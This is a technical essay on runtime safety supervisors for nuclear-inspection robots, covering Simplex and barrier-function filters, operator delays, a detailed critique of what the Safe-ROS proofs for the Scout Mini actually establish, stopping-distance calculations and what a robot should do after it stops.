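Replacing the planner's command with zero speed is a simple case of a general design called Simplex. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that Simplex pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. A monitor switches control to the simple controller when the system approaches an unsafe region. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the same arrangement for controllers that use machine learning, because design and testing cannot guarantee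 that such a system will encounter only the situations people anticipated.

The backup controller can do more than stop the robot. Suppose it can bring the robot back to the middle of an aisle from up to 30 centimetres to one side. The monitor has to switch to the backup before the robot strays any further. If engineers have proved that the backup works for distances of up to 20 centimetres only, the monitor has to switch by that point, even though the backup could recover from further out.

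The planner's freedom therefore depends on how much engineers have proved about the backup. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) try to increase this freedom for mobile robots. Their system has several backup controllers and calculates the safe region for the robot's current circumstances. They report that the design kept the robot safe when they introduced faults and when a controller trained by imitation was driving.

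Simplex needs a moment at which to switch. A control barrier function adjusts the planner's command continuously instead. Engineers choose a function h of the robot's state x, such as its position, so that h is zero or positive when the robot is safe and negative when it is not. A command is acceptable if

dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes under that command, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The command may reduce h quickly when h is large, but the permitted rate of decrease shrinks as h gets smaller, and at h = 0 the command may not reduce h at all. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) gives the formal version of this condition and the result that a robot that starts in the safe set stays in it as long as its commands keep satisfying the condition.

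For a robot driving straight at a drum, h could be the distance d to the drum minus the 5 centimetres that the robot must keep clear. Driving at speed v reduces h at the rate v. If α(h) is simply h per second, the condition becomes

v ≤ d − 0.05,

with d in metres and v in metres per second. At 55 centimetres from the drum the robot may travel at 0.5 metres per second, at 15 centimetres it may travel at 0.1, and at 5 centimetres it has to be stationary. If the planner asks for 0.3 metres per second, the filter leaves the command alone until the robot is 35 centimetres away and then slows it gradually. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes such a filter as changing the proposed command as little as necessary.

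The choice of α determines how early the filter acts. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a setting that ranges from a permissive check, which only rejects commands that would make h negative at the next step, to early and gentle intervention. It also notes that a suitable h is generally difficult to derive. The drum example is easy because it assumes the robot can change speed instantly. If a robot needs some distance to brake, h must also depend on its speed.

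The guarantee also depends on measuring the state accurately. If the lidar overestimates distance by 10 centimetres, a drum 5 centimetres away appears to be 15 centimetres away, and the filter still allows 0.1 metres per second. The robot then hits the drum at about 5 centimetres per second, although every command satisfied the condition as the filter calculated it. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* and *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) develop versions that allow for such errors. Allowing for larger errors generally keeps the robot further from the drum.

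Jäger and colleagues point out that filters can also make a robot chatter, meaning its commands fluctuate rapidly. Neither a filter nor a backup controller necessarily protects the mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work mainly checks for immediate dangers such as collisions, not whether the vehicle can still reach its remaining checkpoints within its budget. An inspection robot could make a series of safe detours around misplaced drums and end up without enough charge to leave the room.

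### A person at a screen

Remote operators react more slowly than any of these systems. Suppose the camera picture arrives 0.3 seconds late, the operator takes a second to react, and the stop command takes 0.2 seconds to reach the robot. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot travels 75 centimetres before it begins to brake. With an automatic supervisor that reacts in 0.1 seconds, it travels 5 centimetres. Even at 0.1 metres per second, the robot travels 15 centimetres during the operator's delay, so a person cannot be the backup for a rule that acts 5 centimetres from a drum. A person is better suited to problems that develop over minutes, such as a slowly rising dose rate.

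Inattention further limits the claim that can be made for a human operator. An operator who looks away for a tenth of the time will miss roughly a tenth of sudden events, however skilled they are. A good supervisor probably makes this worse, because an operator who has had nothing to do for weeks has little reason to keep watching. The operator may also not be independent of the robot, since a dirty camera can mislead both the person and the robot's image classifier. A frozen video feed is particularly deceptive because the robot appears to have stopped.

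Designers also have to decide when the operator may overrule the supervisor. Abeywickrama and colleagues block the operator's commands outside patrol mode. This prevents the operator from speeding the robot up in a high-dose area, but also from driving a halted robot out. If a faulty dose meter caused the halt, a worker may have to enter the room for no good reason. As a compromise, the supervisor could accept a stop command in every mode and allow slow driving after a halt, once a second person has confirmed the release.

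### A simple guard or a reasoning supervisor?

Anderson and Dennis say that the simplest effective protection is always preferable, and that the comparison of options should show this. For a pond collision that would give someone a dose of less than 2 mSv, whiskers and a relay may well be enough. A reasoner that prevents the same collision more gracefully would need a second sensor, a verified program and a timer to reduce a risk that is already small.

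A reasoner can also fail in more ways than a guard. Both can fail to act or act unnecessarily, but a reasoner can also choose the wrong manoeuvre, such as turning away from one drum and into another that its sensor missed. The safety case therefore has to cover every movement the reasoner can command.

The argument for a reasoner is strongest when cutting the power doesn't remove the danger. Three of the four rules for the Scout Mini's supervisor require the robot to drive somewhere, which a relay cannot make it do. A robot may therefore need different kinds of supervisor for different hazards.

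A site can also use both for the same hazard, with the reasoner acting first and the guard as a last resort. Anderson and Dennis think it unlikely that a project would need both to make the risk ALARP, but they allow for it where defence in depth requires it. The combination can make the reasoner easier to justify. With the busy robot from the earlier example, which has 150 demands a year, a guard that fails once in 1,000 demands would allow a collision about every seven years. If a reasoner dealt with nine out of ten demands first, the guard would face 15 a year, and a collision would occur about every 67 years. The team would only have to show that the reasoner fails no more than one time in ten, which takes about 30 tests without a failure by the 3/p rule.

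This calculation assumes that the reasoner and the guard fail independently, but a pipe that is both outside the lidar's view and too thin for the whiskers to catch would make both fail at once. The two can also interfere with each other. If the reasoner is driving the robot out of a high-dose area and a whisker brushes the door frame, the guard cuts the power and the robot is stuck. Letting the reasoner switch the guard off would prevent this, but engineers could then no longer make a strong claim for the guard on its own, because it would work only if the reasoner left it on. Where a collision could split a container, it is probably better not to let the reasoner override the guard, and to accept that the robot will occasionally have to be retrieved.

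## What exactly has been proved about a verified supervisor?

Engineers can test a whisker switch by pressing it thousands of times. A software supervisor also needs evidence about its logic. Formal verification can supply some of that evidence by proving mathematically that a program, or a model of the program, satisfies a stated property. Safe-ROS, the supervisor that Benjumea and colleagues built for the Scout Mini in 2025, is convenient to examine because it has a single rule and their paper includes the requirement, the main parts of the code and the properties they proved.

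The proofs cover less than the word "verified" might suggest. One is about the supervisor's beliefs, and the other is about a simplified model of the program that passes commands to the motors. Neither proof includes the figure of 5 centimetres.

### From a laser reading to a stop

The lidar's flattened scan goes to both the planner and a Java program that runs outside ROS. The program finds the smallest distance in each scan and, if it is below 0.05 metres, gives the supervisor the belief "too close".

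The supervisor is an agent written in Gwendolen, a programming language in which decisions follow from explicit beliefs, goals and intentions. Benjumea and colleagues chose it mainly because it comes with a model checker, and they acknowledge that few people use it. The agent has one plan. When it acquires the belief "too close", it performs the action "stop moving" and then adds the belief "stopped". The action makes the Java program send the value "true" as a ROS message.

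That message goes to what Benjumea and colleagues call an interceptor, a short Python program that acts as the relay between the planner and the motors. The interceptor then replaces the planner's commands with zero velocity.

### From "immediately" to "eventually"

Benjumea and colleagues entered their rule, which tells the robot to stop immediately, in FRET, a tool that translates restricted English into logic. The result was

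G (too_close → F stopped).

G means "at every moment", F means "now or at some later moment", and the arrow means "implies". Together they require that whenever the robot is too close to something, it has stopped or will stop later.

If the robot gets too close at step 3 of a run, the formula is true whether the robot stops at step 4 or step 4,000,000. It is also true if the robot never gets too close, because an implication is true when its first half is false. No finite test can prove the formula false, since a robot that is still moving might stop later. The formula also doesn't require the robot to stay stopped.

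"Immediately" became "eventually" because the model checker cannot represent explicit times, or even "at the next step", although FRET can express deadlines. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest a remedy for future work, based on an earlier study of vehicle platoons in which researchers extracted the agent's code to check its timing separately.

A later paper, *Safe-SDL* (2026), describes the property incorrectly. It proposes safety mechanisms for laboratories in which AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. It presents Safe-ROS as an example of formal verification, with a requirement that the robot "must stop within the specified time bound". The Safe-ROS property has no time bound, so a laboratory that relied on this description would wrongly believe that the design's reaction time had been proved.

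### What the model checker examined

The model checker, AJPF, runs the agent's actual program instead of a separate model of it. Benjumea and colleagues used it to check the property that whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped.

The agent's belief "stopped" can be wrong, because the agent adds it straight after performing its stop action, without reading the wheel speed or anything else that would show whether the robot is still moving. If the stop message got lost, or a motor driver stuck at full power, the agent would believe the robot had stopped while it drove into a drum, and the proved property would still be true.

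According to *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017), AJPF's property language has separate symbols for an agent's beliefs, its actions and what is true in its environment. Engineers could therefore use AJPF to try to prove that the agent performs "stop moving" whenever it believes it is too close. A proof would at least establish that the agent issues the command. To connect the agent's belief that it has stopped to the robot's motion, they could let it form that belief only when an independent speed sensor reads zero, and have the power cut if that takes too long.

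The inputs are a more serious problem. A model checker cannot use a real lidar, so engineers write a verification environment, a small program that supplies the agent with beliefs at random. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) explains why this matters, using the example of a robot that searches for a human. The robot can learn that it sees somebody only through perception. If the environment never supplied that perception, the model checker could examine only how the robot behaves when it sees nobody. The environment therefore chose at random between "sees a human" and "does not see a human" each time the robot looked. A property proved this way holds for any order of events, including orders that would never occur in a real building.

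The verification environment printed in the Safe-ROS paper randomly chooses only whether to supply the belief "stopped". It never supplies "too close", and the paper's description of the code agrees with the listing. The printed agent has no other way to acquire that belief. As printed, the first half of the implication is therefore false in every run, so the property is true whatever the agent would do near an obstacle. An agent that had no plans, or one that sped up when it got too close, would pass the same check.

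This can happen easily, because a model checker reports an empty success in the same way as a real one. A standard precaution is to check whether the tool can also prove that the triggering condition never occurs. If AJPF could prove that the agent never believes it is too close, the original result would provide no evidence about whether the agent stops.

The repair is also simple, since the environment only needs a second random choice that sometimes supplies "too close". The agent would very probably pass the repaired check, because adding "stopped" is the next step in its only plan. The listing is an excerpt, and the full code is public and may already include the missing choice. The gap is therefore in the printed evidence, and the agent itself may be sound. A licensee would still want to see the repaired check before relying on the result.

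The printed plan would also weaken even a repaired proof, because it adds the belief "stopped" but never removes it. Unless other code removes it, the agent still believes it has stopped after the robot drives away. The second half of the implication is then true for every later obstacle, so the check would test only the first stop of each run.

For an agent this small, a careful reader can learn about as much from the plan as from the proof. Model checking becomes more useful as the number of rules grows. If the agent also had to return to the start on a low battery and leave the room at high radiation, the rules could interact in an order nobody had thought of. AJPF would try every order, provided it had an environment that triggered every rule.

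Dinh and Holvoet observe in *A framework for verifying autonomous robotic agents against environment assumptions* that most methods for verifying agents either check the agent's internal reasoning without considering its operating environment or deal with one specific type of environment.

### What the Dafny proof covers

The agent's stop signal can't stop the robot if the planner's commands still reach the motors, so Benjumea and colleagues also verified the logic of the interceptor. They used Dafny, a language in which programmers state what each part of a program must guarantee. Dafny tries to prove that those guarantees hold for every possible input.

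The model has one stored value, a flag that records whether the agent has requested a stop. Dafny proved three things about it:

- The flag is off when the program starts.
- After each message from the agent, the flag matches the message, so "true" turns it on and "false" turns it off.
- When a velocity command arrives, the output is zero if the flag is on and the unchanged command if it is off.

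These facts are useful, particularly that no command from the planner, however strange, can get past the flag. But the interceptor on the robot is a Python program, and Benjumea and colleagues wrote the Dafny model separately, leaving out the parts that send and receive ROS messages. The proof does not show that the Python program behaves like the model.

The Dafny model and the Python program can differ in how they represent a velocity command. In the model, the command consists of three whole numbers. A real ROS velocity command has six decimal numbers, three for movement in a straight line and three for turning. If the Python program set the forward speed to zero but did not also set the rate of turn to zero, the robot could swing a corner into a drum, and the Dafny proof would still hold.

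Benjumea and colleagues say that a stop request replaces both "current and new" velocity commands with zero, but the model also falls slightly short of this. In the model, a stop request only turns on the flag, and the zero goes out when the planner sends its next command. If the planner sends ten commands a second, the wait is at most a tenth of a second, in which a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second travels up to 5 centimetres. If the planner crashes just after sending "drive forward", no further command arrives and the model never sends a zero. Many motor drivers stop by themselves when commands cease, but that protection is outside the model. Sending a zero as soon as the stop request arrives would fix this.

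The first proved fact also has a safety consequence. Because the flag is off at the start, the interceptor passes on the planner's commands before it has received anything from the agent. If the Java program fails to start, the robot drives without a supervisor. A more cautious design would start with the flag on and require the agent to send an "all clear" several times a second, so that a crash or a broken connection would stop the robot. Engineers would then have to prove timing properties, and the present model leaves out time.

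Nuclear suppliers already have ways to make sure that the code that runs matches the model. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes a system that Framatome sells for reactor protection. Engineers draw a diagram of function blocks, and a program translates it into C code. A checker that shares no source code with the translator then confirms that every block and connection in the diagram appears in the C code and that the blocks run in a permissible order. Once the checker has confirmed this, a compiler called CompCert turns the C code into instructions for the processor. CompCert comes with a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves the program's meaning.

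This proof does not cover some of the code that CompCert uses to copy blocks of memory, which Berard and Kreckel are working to replace with a proved version. Reactor protection justifies far more effort than supervising a robot whose worst collision would give somebody a small dose. For the Scout Mini, it would take less work to run the Python program and the Dafny model on the same long list of messages and compare their outputs.

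### How does a stop end?

The paper gives two different accounts of how the robot starts moving again. According to the text, the interceptor resumes normal forwarding when no new stop signals arrive. In the Dafny model, the flag stays on until a "false" message arrives. The printed Java code sends "true" when the agent stops the robot but never sends "false".

If the Python program works like the Dafny model, the printed code would leave the robot stopped until somebody restarted the interceptor. Staying stopped is safe in front of a drum, but it ends the mission and may require a person to enter the room.

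If the Python program works as the text describes, it has a rule for what to do when no signal arrives, which the model lacks, and the proof doesn't cover the moment when the robot starts to move. What happens then depends on how often the agent repeats its signal. The agent's plan runs when the agent acquires the belief "too close", and the printed Java code adds that belief but never withdraws it. On this evidence alone, the agent would send "true" only once. The interceptor would treat the silence that followed as permission to move, and the robot could drive into the obstacle it had just stopped for.

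The supervisor stopped the robot repeatedly in simulation, so the program used in the tests must have been more complete than this, or the team must have restarted it between stops. Perhaps the program withdraws the belief whenever the scan is clear. If it also repeats the stop signal for as long as the obstacle is near, a robot stopped beside a fixed wall could never back away, because the interceptor discards every command, including reverse commands.

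A safety case needs a single answer to this question. The simplest is probably for the interceptor to hold the stop until it receives an explicit release, with a rule stating who or what may send one. The Dafny model already behaves this way, so the proof would then describe the intended design.

### Five centimetres from what?

The requirement refers to an obstacle within 5 centimetres of the robot. The printed Java code compares the smallest distance in the scan with 0.05 metres, but a lidar measures distance from its own position, not from the edge of the robot's body.

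Suppose the lidar is 25 centimetres behind the front edge of the robot. The front edge touches a drum when the lidar reads 25 centimetres, so the robot hits the drum before the reading falls to 5. To leave a gap of 5 centimetres in front, the limit there would have to be 30 centimetres. The limit would have to be different at the sides and corners, where the distance from the lidar to the edge is different. Many lidars of this general type also cannot measure an object only 5 centimetres away.

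Benjumea and colleagues report that the robot did stop for obstacles in the laboratory. This is hard to reconcile with the printed comparison unless the lidar was at the very edge of the robot, so the program they ran may have used another limit or corrected the distances for the robot's shape. Neither proof would reveal such a difference, and both would still succeed if someone changed 0.05 to 0.005, because the verification environment replaces the Java code that makes the comparison and the Dafny model begins after the agent has decided to stop.

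### The links outside both proofs

The table follows a stop through the whole system.

| Link in the chain | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The lidar measures the distance to the obstacle | Tests only |
| ROS programs flatten the scan and deliver it | Tests only |
| The Java code compares the smallest distance with the limit | Tests only |
| The agent responds to "too close" | Model checking, but the printed environment never supplies "too close" |
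| The stop message reaches the interceptor | Tests only |
| The interceptor replaces commands with zero | Dafny proof of a model, and tests of the Python program |
| The motors bring the robot to rest | Tests only |

Nearly every row depends on the computer, the operating system and Docker, the packaging software in which the programs run. Benjumea and colleagues note that the operating system and Docker are not verified to functional safety standards. They suggest using a certified operating system or running a verified program directly on the hardware.

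The paper acknowledges most of these limits. It says that its model checking does not account for perception errors, message delays or actuator uncertainty, and that the guarantees apply mainly to the supervisor's internal decisions. It also says that it does not show how the safety of the whole system follows from the interaction between supervisor and controller. But an earlier passage claims that under a verified, independent supervisor "critical safety properties are always preserved". The proofs don't support "always", because if the lidar misses a drum, the supervisor fails even though both proofs still hold.

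The two proofs also leave out the steps between the agent forming a belief and the interceptor receiving a message. To prove that a close obstacle leads to a zero command, engineers would have to show that the agent's action produces the message and that the message arrives. They could assume that the message arrives, rather than prove it, and monitor delivery while the robot is working.

The supervisor was also less independent than would be desirable at a nuclear site. It shared the lidar, the computer and some ROS programs with the controller, which left both open to common-cause failure, although the two systems used different programming languages. Benjumea and colleagues attribute the sharing to limited resources and say that a final version should use separate computers and redundant sensors. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* sets a stricter condition for the same inspection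 task, requiring the control and safety systems to be physically separate and independent.

### What the tests add

Tests are the only evidence that covers the whole chain. Benjumea and colleagues gave the robot a mission to visit three inspection points and return to its starting position. They ran the mission in Gazebo, a robot simulator, using a model of a nuclear waste store, and then with a real Scout Mini in a university laboratory containing cones and barrels.

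In simulation, the supervisor often had to intervene. In the laboratory, the team moved obstacles both before the mission and while the robot was driving, and the robot stopped every time it detected one within the limit.

This is good evidence that the parts can work together. It also makes some of the defects described above less likely, since a program that sent only one stop signal, or reacted only when a drum was inside the robot's body, should have failed quickly. It does not provide a failure rate, because the paper omits the number of trials, along with speeds, stopping distances and delays. With 20 successful stops in a row, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the supervisor fails on fewer than about 14% of demands.

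The robot stopped whenever it detected an obstacle within the limit, but this result does not account for obstacles it failed to detect. To measure those, the team would need an independent record of where each cone was, such as footage from an overhead camera.

All of the reported tests involved obstacles, and none used fault injection, which means deliberately breaking part of the system. Benjumea and colleagues plan to use fault injection and statistical simulation later. Stopping the Java program as the robot approaches a cone would be an especially informative test. If the interceptor matches the Dafny model, its flag stays off and the robot hits the cone. Freezing the last clear scan, or breaking the connection between Java and ROS, could have the same result.

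In another project in the workshop report, researchers used Dafny proofs, message monitors, simulation and a physical test rig to verify a robot arm that grasps space debris. The monitors could detect faults that the researchers injected. Some requirements that had appeared satisfactory in simulation ran into limits of the physical hardware.

### Work since the 2025 paper

The clearest follow-up so far is a plan for better tests. The University of Manchester's project proposal *Simulating the A&V Robot Lab for use in Corroborative Verification* (February 2026) notes that Safe-ROS was simulated in a waste store but physically tested in a laboratory. It proposes to simulate the laboratory, an irregular room with two pillars and several desks, and to run the Scout Mini and its supervisor in that simulation.

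The purpose is corroborative verification, in which engineers compare proofs, simulations and physical tests and use each to correct the others. If the simulated robot stops 8 centimetres from a desk and the real one stops 3 centimetres from it, the difference suggests an error in the simulated lidar, delays or brakes. If the simulated room does not match the real one, engineers cannot tell whether the mismatch between the rooms or an error in simulating the robot caused the difference. The proposal includes the comparison with the real robot only if time allows.

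A related project places a similar layer between a human operator and a robot. Salivio (2026), in *RAICo tests digital twin robot system for nuclear work*, reports that this layer can alter the operator's commands before they reach the robot, which is meant to reduce operating errors.

A hardware cut-off could do the same job as the current supervisor, so the supervisor is mainly useful as a trial of the method on an easy rule. The team's poster, *Towards Verifiable Safety for Autonomous Robots* (2025), suggests adding richer rules, such as returning to a door.

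"Eventually" would be even less adequate for that rule, because a robot that eventually reaches the door may first run out of charge or spend an hour in a high-dose area. The property would need a limit on time, charge or dose. The proof would also have to allow for errors in the robot's position, because an agent can believe it is at the door when it is facing a wall. Before the supervisor could be used in practice, UK licensees or regulators would have to accept Dafny and MCAPL, the software framework that contains the model checker, as suitable tools. Benjumea and colleagues excluded that question from their study.

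## When does stopping the robot make it safe?

Stopping a robot makes it safe only if it stops before it touches anything and does no harm by staying there. Whether it will stop in time is mostly a matter of calculation, while the safety of leaving it there depends on the location. Some machines fall when they lose power, so they cannot simply stop anywhere.

### How fast may the robot go?

A robot with speed v, reaction delay t and braking rate a needs a distance of vt + v²/2a to stop, and the earlier example assumed a delay of 0.1 seconds. A more cautious figure is 0.2 seconds, which leaves time for the lidar to finish a scan, the program to process it and the command to reach the motors. If the brakes slow the robot by 1 metre per second every second, a robot at 0.5 metres per second needs

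0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5² / (2 × 1) = 0.225 metres,

or 22.5 centimetres. To find the highest speed that a margin d allows, we can set the stopping distance equal to d and solve for v:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at.

For a margin of 5 centimetres, this gives a speed of about 0.17 metres per second, or 0.6 kilometres per hour. The delay and the braking rate are illustrative, but a team would use a calculation like this to replace the "X kmph" in the published requirements with a number.

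The Scout Mini can go much faster. According to AgileX Robotics' *SCOUT MINI User Manual* (2023), it weighs 23 kilograms and has three speed modes, with limits of 0.5, 1.5 and 3.0 metres per second. The published top speeds are inconsistent. The manual's specification table gives 10 kilometres per hour and its introduction gives 20, while the product page, AgileX Robotics' *SCOUT MINI*, lists both 10 kilometres per hour and 1.5 metres per second. A safety team would therefore have to measure the top speed. It would also have to measure the braking rate, which the specification table omits, on the actual floor with all the instruments on board.

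The delay can also exceed 0.2 seconds. According to AgileX Robotics' *SCOUT MINI User Manual* (2020), the wheeled base is meant to receive a motion command every 20 milliseconds and has a 500-millisecond timeout. Presumably, if the robot's computer crashes, the base keeps its last speed for half a second before it brakes. The table shows how that would change the stopping distance at the same assumed braking rate.

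| Speed | Stopping distance, 0.2 s delay | Stopping distance, 0.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 2.5 cm | 5.5 cm |
| 0.5 m/s (low mode) | 22.5 cm | 37.5 cm |
| 1.5 m/s (medium mode) | 1.4 m | 1.9 m |
| 3.0 m/s (high mode) | 5.1 m | 6.0 m |

With the half-second delay, the speed limit for a 5-centimetre margin falls to 0.09 metres per second. At low speeds, the delay matters more than the brakes. Doubling the braking rate would raise the limit of 0.17 metres per second only to 0.20, whereas halving the delay would raise it to 0.23.

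The supervisor has to enforce the speed limit as well as the distance. Suppose it relies on the controller to stay below 0.17 metres per second, but the controller drives the robot at 0.5. If the supervisor orders a stop 5 centimetres from a drum, the robot hits the drum at full speed, because it would travel 10 centimetres in the delay before the brakes begin to act.

To enforce the limit, the supervisor must measure the robot's speed independently. The Scout Mini's base reports its speed every 20 milliseconds, but if it calculates this from wheel rotation, it will report zero when the wheels lock and the robot slides across a dusty floor. The supervisor could instead compare successive lidar scans. If the distance to a drum falls from 60 to 55 centimetres in a tenth of a second, the robot is approaching at 0.5 metres per second. However, an error of 1 centimetre in each scan could change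 the result by 0.2 metres per second, which is more than the speed limit. Averaging several scans reduces this error but adds to the delay.

Alternatively, the supervisor could increase the stopping margin with speed. At 0.5 metres per second, it would order a stop 27.5 centimetres from an obstacle, so that the robot comes to rest 5 centimetres away. This margin would have to apply only in the direction of travel. The Scout Mini is 58 centimetres wide, so in an aisle 1 metre wide it has 21 centimetres on each side, and with a margin of 27.5 centimetres all round the robot could not move.

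### Is the robot safe where it stops?

Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that stopping does not automatically put the robot in a safe state, particularly if it stops near a hazard. They say a fuller safety argument would have to define the safe states and the recovery procedures.

Radiation is the clearest example of a hazard that stopping can make worse. At 0.17 metres per second, the robot crosses a hot spot 1 metre wide in about six seconds. If it stops there on a Friday evening and nobody fetches it for 60 hours, it absorbs roughly 36,000 times as much radiation as it would in crossing, because exposure continues even after its battery is flat. At 100 milligray per hour, the dose is 6 gray, more than the 4.1 gray that the four-legged robot Spot is known to have survived.

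Workers who retrieve a stopped robot also receive a dose. Where the dose rate is 10 mSv per hour, a worker who takes 12 minutes to free the robot receives 2 mSv, about the most that Anderson and Dennis expected from a collision by their pond robot. A supervisor that stops the robot unnecessarily there could therefore do as much harm as the accident it is meant to prevent. AgileX Robotics advises users not to push the Scout Mini directly, so the worker may have to lift the 23-kilogram robot while wearing protective clothing. Fitting a handle or a tow point beforehand would shorten the job.

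A stopped robot can also be in the way. In that aisle, it leaves no room for a second robot of the same size to pass. It could also keep a fire door from closing. Clearpath Robotics warns that its Husky A300, a larger wheeled robot, can be a tripping hazard even when it isn't moving. A worker in a mask and overshoes is probably more likely to trip over a stopped robot.

There are four main things a robot can do after the immediate danger of a collision has passed.

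| Action | What it needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Battery power, and people who know that it is waiting | Its dose adds up and its battery runs down |
| Back out the way it came | A record of its last few metres, and a sensor that covers the rear | Steering errors grow with distance; something may have moved in behind it |
| Go to the exit | Its position, a route, enough charge and an open door | The position is wrong, or the route is blocked or highly radioactive |
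| Return to charge | Everything it needs to reach the exit, plus a charge estimate and a way to dock | The distance rule prevents docking; the robot carries dust to the charger |

Waiting is best when the problem will go away soon, such as a trolley that somebody is about to move. The Scout Mini's battery holds about 360 watt-hours, so if the computer and sensors draw 40 watts, the robot can wait for up to nine hours. According to the 2020 manual, a buzzer sounds when the battery falls to 22.5 volts, and the power cuts off at 20.5 volts. If the room is empty, nobody will hear the buzzer, so the robot needs to send the warning outside.

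The robot can back out over short distances without a map. If its heading is wrong by 2 degrees, it drifts sideways by about 3.5 centimetres per metre, so in the 1-metre aisle it would touch a drum after about 6 metres. Reversing is also easier than turning round. The Scout Mini can turn on the spot, but its corners sweep a circle 84 centimetres across. In a 90-centimetre aisle, that leaves only 3 centimetres on each side, and the distance rule would stop the robot halfway through the turn.

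The distance rule also has to change, because it currently blocks the command to reverse. The supervisor could instead allow slow movements that increase the distance to the obstacle, if there is enough room in the direction of travel.

### What does it take to drive out?

A supervisor that only stops the robot needs a distance reading and a way to override the motors. A supervisor that drives the robot to the exit also needs to know where the robot is, which way to go and how to follow the route. These same functions make the autonomous controller hard to trust. If the supervisor uses the controller's position estimate, it will send the robot the wrong way whenever that estimate is badly wrong.

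Stored waypoints remove part of this dependence. Engineers can choose a few points between the inspection area and the door, check each one by hand and keep the list in the supervisor, which then needs no route planner. But the list is useful only if the robot can locate itself relative to the points, because a half-metre error in its estimated position puts every leg of the journey off by half a metre.

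Separate sensors would help the supervisor determine the robot's position. It could have its own lidar to detect a few reflective markers on the walls. A simpler arrangement would be a line on the floor that leads to the door, with a small sensor under the robot to follow it. Factories have long used vehicles that follow lines, and people can install a line in a nuclear store and keep it clear. The robot would still have to find the line first, and dirt could cover it.

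The mine-inspection drone in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* retraces its recorded path when it loses its signal. This is sensible because losing the radio link does not affect the drone's record of where it has been. The record would be much less useful if the sensors that produced it failed. The drone's developers included a dependent failure analysis, which looks for faults that can disable several parts together.

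Driving out is easier to justify if the distance rule still applies on the way, because a wrong waypoint then usually leads only to another stop. If the robot needs to leave a high-dose area five times a year and can only stop, people have to fetch it five times a year. If it can drive out and fails one time in ten, they have to fetch it about once every two years. By the 3/p rule, about 30 successful tests would support that failure rate, far fewer than the team needs for the distance rule. This weaker evidence is acceptable only if a failed exit doesn't make the situation worse, as it would if the robot drove further into the room.

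A person outside could drive the robot out instead. In the 2020 manual, the handheld transmitter has the highest priority, and once it is on, it alone determines the control mode. A supervisor that stops the robot by sending zero-speed commands from the robot's computer would then probably have no effect. The person could drive the robot into a drum at up to 3 metres per second, so the site would want a supervisor that can stop the motors in another way, or at least a locked low-speed mode.

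### What if two rules apply at once?

Published designs differ in what a robot should do when radiation is too high. Under its supervisor's rules, the Scout Mini heads for the exit immediately. The patrol robot designed by Abeywickrama and colleagues halts and waits for retrieval. Heading for the exit makes sense if the robot can navigate reliably and the way out has a lower dose rate, while halting makes sense if an unexpectedly high reading suggests that the robot is lost.

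The Scout Mini's rules can also conflict. Suppose the robot detects high radiation and drives towards the exit, but a trolley is blocking the doorway. The radiation rule still requires it to leave, while the collision rule requires an emergency stop. A third rule requires it to return to its starting position when an obstacle comes within a larger, unspecified distance. If that position is back inside the room, the robot has three incompatible instructions.

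Designers can remove some of this conflict by starting every mission at the exit. The robot then drives to the same place whether it is returning to the start, going to the exit or retreating on a low battery. Designers must still decide when it should stop instead of driving. A collision can release radioactive material at once, while a stationary robot accumulates dose gradually, so stopping should normally take priority.

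A fixed priority still leaves the robot in the doorway, possibly in a high-dose area. Treating the collision rule as a limit on movement would be better, because the robot could retreat from the trolley to the place with the lowest dose rate it has recorded nearby, and wait there. If the rate is 20 milligray per hour in the doorway and 2 milligray per hour three metres back, the robot would absorb 16 milligray over an eight-hour wait instead of 160.

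Backing away can produce a new fault, because the stop then clears and the radiation rule sends the robot towards the door again. The robot could go back and forth until its battery is flat without breaking any rule. A limit on the number of attempts would prevent this. After three attempts, for example, the robot would stay in the low-dose area and alert someone.

The obstacle can be far away, within the larger distance or within the critical distance; the battery can be adequate or critically low; and the radiation can be acceptable or too high. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 situations, few enough for people to write down the right action for each one in advance. The licensee can review the list, and a model checker can confirm that the program follows it.

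Some choices depend on facts that the supervisor cannot measure. A lidar may return similar readings for a plastic sheet hanging in the doorway, a trolley, and a worker who has come to help. Pushing forward might be the best choice if the obstacle is the sheet, but it would be the worst if it is the worker. A supervisor that measures only distance has to stop the robot for all three.

A high radiation reading can also have more than one cause. If radioactive dust has settled on the robot, the reading stays high wherever it goes, and driving to the exit brings the dust to the door. The supervisor could flag a reading that hardly changes over several metres, but a faulty meter would produce the same pattern. If the robot leaves, it may contaminate a clean area, and if it stays, somebody may receive a dose fetching a robot whose only fault is its meter. No ordering of the rules prevents both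 mistakes, but the licensee can limit the consequences of either, for example by treating the area outside the door as contaminated until somebody has checked the robot.

### Robots that fall when the power goes off

Even the Scout Mini may need power to stand still on a ramp. The 2023 manual lists a "servo brake" for parking, which suggests that the motors hold the wheels. If so, cutting the power with a relay could let the robot roll downhill, and the site would need a mechanical brake that engages when the power goes off.

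Stopping a drone in flight does not make it safe. A 2-kilogram drone that loses power 3 metres above the floor lands with about 59 joules of energy, roughly 20 times that of a Scout Mini moving at 0.5 metres per second. It cannot hover for long either, because hovering drains its battery. Its supervisor has to find a clear place to land while enough charge remains, and in a store full of drums the floor directly below may not be clear.

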